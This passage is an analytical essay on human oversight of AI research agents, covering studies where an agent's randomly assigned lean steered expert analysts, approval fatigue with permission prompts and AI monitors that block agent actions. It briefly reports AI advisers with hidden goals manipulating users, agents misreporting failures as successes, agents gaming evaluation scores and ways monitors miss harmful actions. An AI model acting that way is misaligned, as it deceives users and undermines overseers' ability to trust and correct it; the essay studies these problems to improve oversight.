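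People may also spend more time keeping up with agents than steering them. In a two-day role-playing exercise in March, METR (2026) had its staff pretend they had agents with 17 times the time horizon of the models available in February. Most participants estimated they would get three to five times as much done as with the February models, though METR warns that optimism may have skewed the estimates. By the second day, one participant was fully occupied with understanding what two colleagues' imaginary agents had built.

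### Steering before the agent starts

A person can also steer an agent through its instructions, and one sentence there may matter more than any later reply. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three choices that people often treat as one: setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it, and selecting which results to report. In Fujimura's system, a person sets the area in a sentence or two. The agent then lists candidate questions, scores them, gets a critique from a different model, and picks one itself.

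Fujimura spent 13 development runs adjusting the instructions. While the instructions named computer science as the field, the agents mostly proposed studies of computer systems and AI tools. In one run, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own storage and computing. Fujimura then removed the field and suggested looking for societal problems that open data could help with. In the next run, with the same model, 14 of the 15 candidates were societal questions, compared with none in the previous two runs. The agent chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water.

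These were not controlled experiments. The same revision also changed the intended readers and told the agent not to take topics from its own working limits. The choice of model also mattered. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, 15 of 18 questions from Claude Opus 5.5 were about the behaviour of AI models or about research practice. In the next run, with the same readers, only 4 of 15 questions from OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol were about these topics. But the jump from none to 14 is so large that the new wording about the research area very likely caused much of it.

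Fujimura then froze the instructions and reported five runs in a row. All five produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers from other model families rated the papers at or near academic workshop standard. Once a run started, the agents received only fixed messages containing a review or an instruction to resume after a usage limit. A count of interventions would be zero for every run, even though a person had chosen the area and rewritten the instructions a dozen times beforehand.

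### Chemists who steered between phases

People can also steer a project at fixed points, as they did in a collaboration between OpenAI and the chemistry company molecule.one. The project aimed to improve Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction used to make certain drugs, for large-scale manufacturing. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who led the project at molecule.one, describes how the work was divided.

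Chemists gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broad prompts, asking whether a general strategy could improve a type of reaction. The model worked in three phases, generating proposals and ranking them by criteria such as novelty and how practical they were to test. After each phase, the chemists reviewed a shortlist and wrote a "steering prompt". Within each phase, they left the ideas to the model.

The model started with an idea for a greener solvent and moved on to a question about how the reaction works. The chemists then told it to keep the set of starting materials fixed and vary the reaction conditions. The model eventually proposed adding TEMPO, a compound that chemists had mostly used in this reaction to study its mechanism. TEMPO raised the yield, and four reviewers judged the finding novel and important. The project took three months from the first idea to a finished preprint.

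In terms of the five replies, the chemists set a direction, chose among proposals and amended them, but only a few times. Their prompt about reaction conditions narrowed the search to the kind of change that led to TEMPO. It is impossible to tell from one project whether the model would have got there without it.

The model predicted that TEMPO was unlikely to help, and included it mainly to learn about the reaction. It had room to test an unlikely idea because molecule.one's laboratory ran about 5,000 reactions in each of two cycles. sjastrzebski thinks the model would probably have dropped TEMPO if fewer experiments had been available. The large number of tests therefore made up for a poor prediction. In the invented session, a single test tied up all the researcher's GPUs for hours, so choosing the next step well mattered more.

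### How much control researchers want

More human control doesn't always make a system feel more useful. In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, a study from January 2026, 54 researchers used a system of agents to develop research ideas at three levels of control, from low to intensive. Their ratings of how well the system supported them did not rise steadily with control, and their effort shifted from coming up with ideas to checking them. These ratings don't measure the quality of the ideas.

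The eight experts in *Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis* (2026), a pair of workshops about AI tools for research writing, were more definite. They rejected the idea of AI as an author or co-author because they thought it would take away their agency and make their thinking less varied. They liked having agents try several approaches quickly, since they could discard the ones that failed. They also wanted to trace each claim to its source. This is close to choosing among proposals with enough evidence to choose well. But eight people can't represent researchers in general, and their preferences don't show what produces good research.

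### Whether research judgement stays human

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in research judgement, whether in picking important problems, deciding which findings to believe or recognizing a dead end. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, whose agents spend only a minimal fraction of their tokens on high-level planning, similarly says humans are "still central to AI development". In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) of Epoch AI answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

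*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for a human advantage. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

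The agents' initial ideas closely resembled the directions the human authors had taken, so the ideas were not the main problem. But the agents then ruled those ideas out using small or artificial datasets, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished early and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found. The reviewers did not recommend acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing course.

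A person reading those reviews could have sent the agents one message telling them to start again with better data. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, but Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, shows how much such a message can do. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and Mollick called it a "brutal slog". The second was a children's game about ringing bells, so Mollick complained again. Each fix took the model minutes, but it had not noticed any of the problems itself. Mollick supplied a standard for the result and hardly any instructions on how to meet it. Mollick isn't sure whether this reflects a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a vague request.

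The rejected papers are only weak evidence about the future. There were only two, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have favored their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they were not specific to one model, but stronger models have since replaced both. Newer models have also come closer to METR's bar for designing AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks were no surprise and that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

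Anthropic makes two arguments against relying on judgement to keep people central. The first is that research seldom depends on brilliant ideas. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at that. The second is that even if Claude never develops good taste, people who spend their time only on direction could each steer far more work than before. The second argument is persuasive about the pace of research, but even if it is right, people would still choose the direction.

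The other argument is that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. Taste is harder to train, though, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good one, while anyone can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke makes sense.

Models will probably catch up with people soonest on the kinds of judgement that can be checked quickly. Choosing the next step in an investigation is likely to come first, because thousands of finished sessions already show which steps were productive. Anthropic used such sessions to test its models, and a developer could also use them for training. Knowing when a paper is good enough is harder, but expert reviews provide some feedback within weeks. It may take years to learn whether a whole research programme was worthwhile, so people are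 likely to keep the choice of programme the longest.

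## Whether approving a model's proposal is a decision

Suppose an agent proposes 30 next steps over a week, and its supervisor accepts 28 of them unchanged. She may have checked every proposal and rejected the only two bad ones. She may have agreed out of habit, and objected twice because a step needed GPUs that a colleague was using. Or she may have read none of the proposals, and rejected two because they arrived after six in the evening. She accepted 28 out of 30 in all three cases, but only in the first was she choosing the next step in a useful sense.

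### What an acceptance rate can't show

Her acceptance rate is

*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

where *g* is the share of proposals that are good, *a* is the chance that she accepts a good one, and *b* is the chance that she accepts a bad one. If 28 of the 30 proposals are good and she checks perfectly, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the rate is 93%. If she agrees 93% of the time whatever the agent proposes, *a* and *b* are both 0.93 and the rate is again 93%. Oversight depends mostly on *b*, and no one can work out *b* from the acceptance rate alone.

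One way to find *b* is to plant some bad proposals and count how many she accepts. That requires someone to know which proposals are bad. But many research choices have no right answer, because two competent people can choose different measures of success without either being wrong. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that research on over-reliance has mostly studied people who accept wrong advice or reject right advice, so its methods don't fit these choices.

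Randomizing which option the agent favors makes it possible to measure deference, which means choosing an option because the agent favored it when one would otherwise have chosen differently. When an agent and a researcher agree in an ordinary session, they may both have responded to the same evidence. Choosing the agent's favorite by coin flip rules out this explanation, because the flip has no connection to the evidence. A researcher who ignores the agent will match its favorite half the time, even if she strongly prefers one of the options, so agreement well above 50% shows that the agent influenced the choice.

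### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen and colleagues ran such a trial with 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) presented the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

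Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidizes a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board had set a threshold of roughly 3% to 4% for the productivity gain. Participants received data on the farms and had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, which ran Claude Opus 4.8.

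The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces Anthropic's list of them.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Compare farms' levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much productivity changed in each group (difference-in-differences) |
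| Farms to assess | The full membership | Only the farms that enrolled |
| Weighting | By production, so large farms count for more | Every farm counts equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it to all farms |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Hidden instructions gave the agent its side and told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants were not told that the agent had been assigned a side, and none guessed.

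KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers published their analysis plan in a public registry only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. The delay matters little for the main result, which is too large to depend on small choices of method.

### How many decisions the coin settled

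On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favored 86% of the time. Having the agent favor an option rather than the alternative therefore raised that option's chance of being chosen from about 14% to about 86%, an effect of 72 percentage points.

If no analyst chose against the agent out of contrariness, the same 72% is also the share of decisions in which the analyst would have followed the agent whichever side it took. In the other 28%, the analyst would have picked the same option regardless. Half of those choices matched the agent's lean by luck, so the total share that matched was 72 + 14 = 86%. If a few people did go against the agent on purpose, more than 72% must have followed it to produce the same gap, so 72% is a minimum.

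These numbers also show that an approval meant little in the trial. Of every 86 choices that agreed with the agent, only 14, or about one in six, would have been the same if the agent had argued for the other side.

The agent's lean changed the outcome in about 36% of decisions, half of the 72% in which the analyst would have followed either lean. Working alone, she would still have picked an option, and a lean set by a fair coin matches that pick half the time. In another 36% of decisions, she ended up with the option she would have chosen anyway, but only because the coin happened to land that way.

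Participants probably often had no opinion for the agent to overturn. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

People who had already taken a side also gave way. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched, compared with about 7% when it agreed. Since the agent usually spoke first, this comparison probably rests on fewer than 50 of the roughly 200 decisions, but a 53-point difference is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

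IT之家 reports that years of research, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference between experts and novices. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a smaller study in which expertise did seem to matter. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

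The two studies may be compatible, because Iqbal's participants could make real mistakes. Expertise helps a person notice an invalid solution. In the Greenfields trial, both options were valid, so an expert looking for errors would have had no reason to object to either.

### From four small choices to one large one

Each of the four analytical choices looks minor, but together they can determine the recommendation. Here is an invented example. Suppose the advisory service raises productivity by 5% on small farms and 1% on large ones. Small farms make up 80% of the members but only 30% of production. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is

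0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%,

which is above the board's threshold. If farms count by production, the gain is

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%,

which is below it. An analyst who lets the agent choose the weighting has, in this case, let it choose whether the service survives.

Something like this seems to have happened in the trial. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues tried to predict each participant's recommendation from only the four coin flips on the analytical decisions. They got 82% right, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. With 50 participants, that gap is only about ten people, and an exploratory result needs a new trial to confirm it. But the mechanism is plausible, since the analytical choices produce the estimate and the estimate is supposed to determine the recommendation.

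The direct test gave a weaker result. When the agent favored a particular recommendation, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make it, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each participant made only one recommendation, so the test compared two groups of about 25. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the trial could neither confirm an effect of 17 points nor rule one out. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and was also not significant.

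The smaller direct effect is partly good news, because it suggests that the analysts paid attention to their estimates when making the final decision. But by then the agent had influenced most of the choices behind those estimates. A supervisor who approves each step casually and examines only the conclusion may miss this kind of influence, because the conclusion can follow from the steps.

### How the analysts explained their choices

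When questioned after the task, most participants remembered their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

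Analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence. Someone who asks "why did you weight farms equally?" normally wants to hear about farms, and a person can be convinced by a colleague's argument and repeat it without crediting the colleague. The ownership ratings are also consistent with some awareness, since nearly half the participants did not rate the recommendation as more theirs.

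These answers are the evidence a reviewer would usually have, which is a problem because a good justification might come from someone who had weighed both options or from someone who had read one paragraph by the agent. Turner similarly concludes that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

### Whether the analysts had stopped deciding

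The trial shows that the agent's lean settled most of the analytical choices. To conclude that people who approve an agent's proposals no longer decide anything, one must also assume that the choices mattered, that following the agent was not itself a sensible judgement, and that people behave the same way in their own research.

The obvious objection is that both options were always defensible, so following the agent did very little harm. Someone who would be happy with either of two restaurants can let a friend pick without losing the ability to choose. An analyst with limited time might reasonably save her attention for decisions she could get wrong.

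That defence works for each choice separately but less well for all four, which together largely determined the recommendation. The choices also depended on what the cooperative valued, such as whether a large farm should count for more than a small one. Herdagdelen and colleagues argue that such judgement calls are becoming a larger part of expert work because AI is taking over the tasks with checkable answers. If so, judgement calls are where approval most needs to be a real decision.

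People don't reliably resist bad advice when following it would hurt them more, either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The 233 participants rated the options for each decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. One option in each set was designed to be the best. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse one, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions and 20 on emotional ones. More than three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. Unlike the Greenfields agent, these advisers had an aim that conflicted with the user's interests, and the participants were not doing professional work. The experiment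 therefore shows that bad advice can persuade people, but not how often an expert would accept it from an agent that argues honestly.

It can also be rational to defer to a good adviser. Suppose an analyst has no idea which of two methods is better, but believes that the agent picks the better one 60% of the time. She should then follow the agent every time. If she followed it on only 60% of decisions, she would get the better method just 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Even an analyst who trusts the agent only slightly can therefore be expected to agree with it at a high rate.

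The calculation changes if she has an opinion. If she is 70% sure that her method is better, and the agent disagrees for independent reasons, she should switch only if she thinks the agent is right more than 70% of the time. The 60% who switched when they disagreed with the agent may have reasoned this way, or they may just have found it easier to agree.

They had some grounds for trusting the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that using AI cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. Someone who refused the agent's help to stay independent would probably have done worse work.

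But this evidence concerns errors, and neither option in the four decisions was an error. An agent can write excellent regression code without information on whether the board cares more about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. Asking for the best argument on the other side would also have taken only a minute, but in 39% of decisions the participants neither asked nor took a view. Deferring on those decisions may have been reasonable, but the participants seem to have given it little thought.

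Even fully rational deference weakens approval as a check. If a supervisor agrees because she trusts the agent, her approval shows that she trusts it and adds almost nothing to what the agent already wrote. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they went along with it, because its random preferences determined most of the analysis either way.

The loss is greater when many teams use the same model. When the agent wasn't assigned a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If ten teams analyzed the Greenfields data with that agent and followed it as readily as the participants did, their reports would look like ten independent opinions, although most of the choices would come from one model. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus and a loss of independence in AI safety reviews.

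Supervisors may also find it hard to shift an agent's preferences by stating their own. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many teams of social scientists used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A later analysis of that project found that the researchers' beliefs about immigration affected how they set up their models, and through that their estimates. When the new study gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief in their prompts, the average estimate for each barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. That is reassuring if one worries about agents flattering their users, but it also means that telling an agent what you believe may not lead it to make the choices you would have made.

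The assumption that people behave the same way in their own research is the hardest to defend. The task used synthetic data, and the answer had no consequences for real farms. Participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A researcher who has spent three years on a question usually has firm opinions about how to measure it and will have to defend those choices to reviewers. The researchers acknowledge these limits and also note that they told the agent to take a side, so it may have argued harder for one option than an ordinary agent would.

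Long research sessions also differ from the trial in ways that could increase deference. Participants made five decisions in about an hour. A supervisor who accepts proposals unchanged for a week makes many more, often while she is busy with something else, and the agent usually knows the recent results better than she does. No one has run the same trial on people's own projects, so nobody knows which influences are stronger.

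The trial suggests that when the agent proposes an option first on a choice with no right answer, a person's agreement is weak evidence that she preferred the option on its merits. It doesn't show that people no longer decide, because the analysts settled at least some choices themselves and the trial didn't test whether they would have rejected a plainly bad proposal.

### What people do with permission prompts

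There is more evidence about plainly bad proposals, but it concerns permission to act, not the choice of the next step. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article, reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but gives no dates or sample size. It attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

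A high approval rate doesn't by itself suggest that people approve by reflex, because most commands are harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a newer, higher rate of 97% and said that a rate so high suggests many people click through by reflex. But if only 3% of commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The 93% figure and the supervisor's 28 out of 30 don't suggest reflexive approval on their own either.

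The article also describes an experiment that avoids the problem by planting bad proposals. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the earlier formula, *b* was about 0.86 on average and 0.95 late in a session.

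The testers had less reason to be careful than people at work. They had no projects of their own to protect, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it was arguing for replacing it with an automatic check. But with a refusal rate of 5%, real users could do much better than the testers and still miss most dangerous commands. The drop within sessions is also hard to explain by low stakes alone, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

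In the same article, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is much closer than a permission prompt to a proposed next step in research, so this is the best evidence that people at work still use their judgement when they approve an agent's proposals. Plans also appear less often than permission prompts, take some reading, and describe what the agent intends in terms the user cares about.

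The 39% rejection rate doesn't establish whether approving a plan is a decision, because rejection rates, like acceptance rates, don't show why users chose as they did or what else they would have accepted. Some users may reject a plan to add a detail they forgot to mention, and those who accepted the other 61% might have accepted a different plan as readily. Analysts in the Greenfields trial chose against the agent 14% of the time, yet the agent's leaning still determined nearly three-quarters of the decisions.

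### Older research on automated advice

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a similar behaviour, the anchoring effect, in which the first number or suggestion that people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. KIberblick compares the agent in the trial to an anchor because the agent usually spoke first. The comparison fits the timing, but an anchor can be an arbitrary number, whereas the agent gave reasons, which participants later repeated.

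The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts an older experiment on anchoring in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced them as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents denied it and said they had relied on the features of the property. Greenfields participants likewise explained their choices by citing the analysis and rarely mentioned the AI agent.

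Another older study compared how 50 professional readers of mammograms performed with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. One possible reason is that readers search unmarked areas less carefully when they expect the software to mark suspicious ones. Six people is a very small group, and the finding doesn't mean that the software made readers worse in general. But it suggests that experts can perform worse when they use a tool that is less capable than they are.

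These studies used simpler tools and shorter tasks, so they suggest what to look for in people who supervise agents but don't measure how strongly agents influence them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply research on automation to agents and argue that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". They add that people may lose the skills they need for oversight over time because they use them less, a concern that a one-hour trial can't address. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure how fast this happens with agents.

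### Measuring deference in an ordinary session

A research group could run a small version of the coin-flip trial on itself. Its members would agree in advance that their agent may sometimes choose its recommendation at random, without knowing when. Whenever the agent considered two options about equally good, it would flip a coin to decide which to recommend, and the group would record whether the researcher followed the recommendation. The effect of the recommendation is twice the agreement rate minus 100%, so 86% agreement gives 72 points and 50% gives zero. With 50 such choices, an agreement rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The random recommendations would do little harm to the research, provided the agent was right that the options were about equally good.

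A simpler method is for the researcher to write down what she would do before she reads the proposal, which KIberblick recommends so that the first anchor is her own. Comparing her notes with her final choices shows how often she changes her mind, and in which direction. This can't measure how much she would normally defer, because forming an opinion first is likely to make her more independent, which is an advantage if she wants her approval to count as a decision.

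The agent could also present its proposals differently. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest case for both options, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner wants written instructions that make an agent point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner also wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions.

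Most participants in the trial could probably have met the easier half of that standard, explaining the choices, by repeating the agent's arguments. Those arguments are less help in saying how the result would change if the agent has argued for only one side. The Greenfields analyst would have to run the numbers with both weightings, and if one gave 4.2% and the other 2.2%, she would see that she had a decision to make.

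## Overseeing work that no one approves step by step

The experiment with planted commands suggests that approval catches fewer bad actions than people expect, and many users have stopped approving each action anyway. A common worry is that oversight weakens as the supervisor's role shrinks. The argument goes like this:

1. People step in less often while agents work.
2. Stepping in is how people catch agents' errors.
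3. Nothing else catches those errors.
4. More errors therefore get through.

Even if the first three statements are true, the fourth follows only if agents do as much work as before and make errors as often. The number of errors that get through is

*E* = *n* × *r* × *m*

where *n* is the number of steps the agents take, *r* is the share of steps with an error, and *m* is the share of errors that nobody catches. Suppose agents take 100 steps, 10% of the steps contain an error, and the supervisor misses 40% of the errors. Four errors get through. A better model then cuts the error rate to 4%, while the supervisor relaxes and misses 70%. Only 2.8 errors get through, even though she is paying much less attention. But if the agents also take four times as many steps, the number rises to 11.2.

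Chan and colleagues, who work with the AI policy research organization GovAI, call the same problem an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They count someone as overseeing research only if that person understands it and uses that understanding to control it.

The paper describes ways automation can narrow the gap. Agents can take over routine work and leave people more time for review. They also produce fuller logs than human researchers do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. But automation can also widen the gap. Agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, or use the time they save to speed up research instead of reviewing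 it. The paper doesn't try to determine which effects are larger, because the necessary data don't exist yet.

### What people catch by stepping in

Good evidence shows that people step in less within a single session. Anthropic's staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 in late 2025. But at these rates, a researcher who now runs two sessions in the time one used to take makes 6.6 interventions instead of 5.4, so she may be correcting agents more often while giving each one less attention.

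It's less clear that people catch errors by stepping in. Only about a third of the interruptions in Anthropic's Claude Code data added missing context or a correction. In the experiment with planted commands, 86% of testers let a clearly dangerous one through. If people miss dangerous commands that often, giving up approval loses little protection, and replacing it with even a mediocre automatic check would be an improvement.

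Research errors are different. In the invented session, the researcher found the flawed test by reading the memory log, and her intervention only passed on what she had found. Fewer interventions are therefore a bad sign if people have stopped reading the logs, but a good one if they still read them and find less to correct.

Even when no one approves each step, other safeguards can catch many dangerous actions. In Anthropic's data from its public API, 80% of tool uses came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring approval. These safeguards are less likely to catch mistaken research. No security system would have blocked restoring an old evaluation script, which was a poor test of the hypothesis but not dangerous.

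### Two hours to review a day's work

A supervisor who wanted to check everything would soon run out of time. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday come to 24.8 agent-hours, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* works out. If a researcher spends two hours of her day on review, she has about 4.8 minutes for each of those hours. At 5.7 agent-workdays, slightly below the six to one that Wilmers and colleagues found across Anthropic, her agents would work 45.6 hours a day, and she would have

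120 minutes / 45.6 ≈ 2.6 minutes

for each agent-hour. Giving each one ten minutes would take 7.6 hours, almost her whole working day.

This calculation overstates the problem when agents spend much of their time waiting. The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project spent about 90% of the time waiting. If that were typical, the 45.6 hours would include only about 4.6 hours of activity, and the researcher would have 26 minutes for each active hour. She also doesn't need to divide her time evenly. She could spend 12 minutes on each of the day's ten most important decisions and ignore the rest, if she had a way to identify those ten.

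Supervisors can't feasibly read everything that agents write in a large project. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation of AI research skills in which the agents generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks.

Transect presents a program of the same name that turns the record of a long run into a timeline. The timeline shows when the agents used tools, handed work to subagents or changed what they were doing, and a language model labels each phase. A reviewer can click through from any label to the original text. In one 13-million-token run, the timeline showed that the agents had spent their effort on operations and on writing their paper, with little sign of a sustained search for hypotheses. Someone approving each step could easily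 have missed this, since every step might have looked reasonable.

The labels can be wrong, and results for the same run can differ depending on how the analysis is set up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which developed the program, therefore says in its blog post *Transect* (2026) that reviewers need to check both the passages behind a label and how the software arrived at it. These checks use up some of the time the program saves, but take far less than 16 weeks.

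### Automatic checks before an action

Automatic checks are the closest substitute for human approval, because they also come before the agent acts. The simplest is a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code instead uses classifiers to judge actions in the user's place.

Anthropic also runs a real-time monitor on the agents that do its research and engineering. The monitor examines what an agent is about to do and can block or change it. Wheatley explains that Anthropic tracks oversight partly because one agent can now pass dozens of tasks to subagents, making the work harder for a person to follow. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at the same time in August 2026.

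IT之家 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions, or roughly 700 a day. A person who needed one minute per decision would take about 8,000 working years to judge a billion, so human approval could not replace this monitor.

### Review after the fact

A second system at Anthropic analyzes what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to people. If a person spends an hour on each, human review of all the company's agents takes little more than one employee's working week.

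Fifty transcripts may be enough if the ranking is good. Most flagged transcripts are probably harmless, and anyone who had to read thousands would soon pay as little attention as someone clicking through permission prompts. But people see only one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the system depends heavily on how well software ranks them. A serious problem that the software ranks 5,000th will probably never reach a person.

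Review after the fact can't prevent an action, but reviewers can use information that didn't exist when the agent acted. For example, they can compare the agent's report with the raw logs and find that it described a failure as a success. They can also find patterns across sessions, such as an agent that gives up whenever a program runs slowly. Anthropic's published figures cover monitoring for problematic behaviour but don't show how often anyone reviews the quality of the research.

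### What the monitoring figures leave out

The share of blocked decisions combines how often agents try something harmful, how many of those attempts the monitor catches and how often it blocks something harmless. 杨 points out that this share is not an error rate or a measure of how often agents behave dangerously. Very different situations can produce the same count. Here are two invented examples, each with a billion decisions.

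| | Few harmful attempts, good monitor | Many harmful attempts, weak monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 2,300 | 1,300 |
| Total blocked | 21,300 | 21,300 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1,000 | 80,000 |

Both monitors block about one decision in 47,000, but the weak one misses 80 times as many harmful actions. Changes in the block rate over time are ambiguous for the same reason. If Anthropic reports next year that its monitor blocks one decision in 100,000, its agents may have improved, or they may have started doing harmful things that the monitor doesn't recognize.

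Random sampling is a slow way to estimate how many harmful actions were missed when such actions are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one unblocked action in 47,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to check about 141,000 unblocked actions and find none that were harmful. At a minute each, this would take 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Planting harmful actions takes much less effort. If the monitor blocks 190 of 200 planted actions, its catch rate is 95%, give or take three points, but only for the kinds of action the testers thought of. Wen and colleagues predicted none of the tricks their nine agents used to raise their scores, so a test based on the researchers' predictions would have missed all of those tricks.

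A count of blocked actions also covers only the actions that the monitor checks. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal pipelines went without a safety filter for 11 months. That filter screened conversations, not agents' actions, but the same thing could happen to an action monitor. The count would then be zero, just as it would if the agents had done nothing that needed blocking.

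Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of action by Claude that nobody intended, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Monitors may therefore catch a smaller share of new models' harmful or unwanted attempts than past tests suggest, and companies will have to keep repeating the tests.

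### Planned checkpoints

A planned checkpoint is a moment, chosen in advance, when the agent has to wait for a person. The chemists at molecule.one reviewed a shortlist after each phase, and in the Berlin group a researcher approves the agent's opening plan. Checkpoints let a supervisor focus on a few decisions instead of spreading her attention over every hour of the agent's work.

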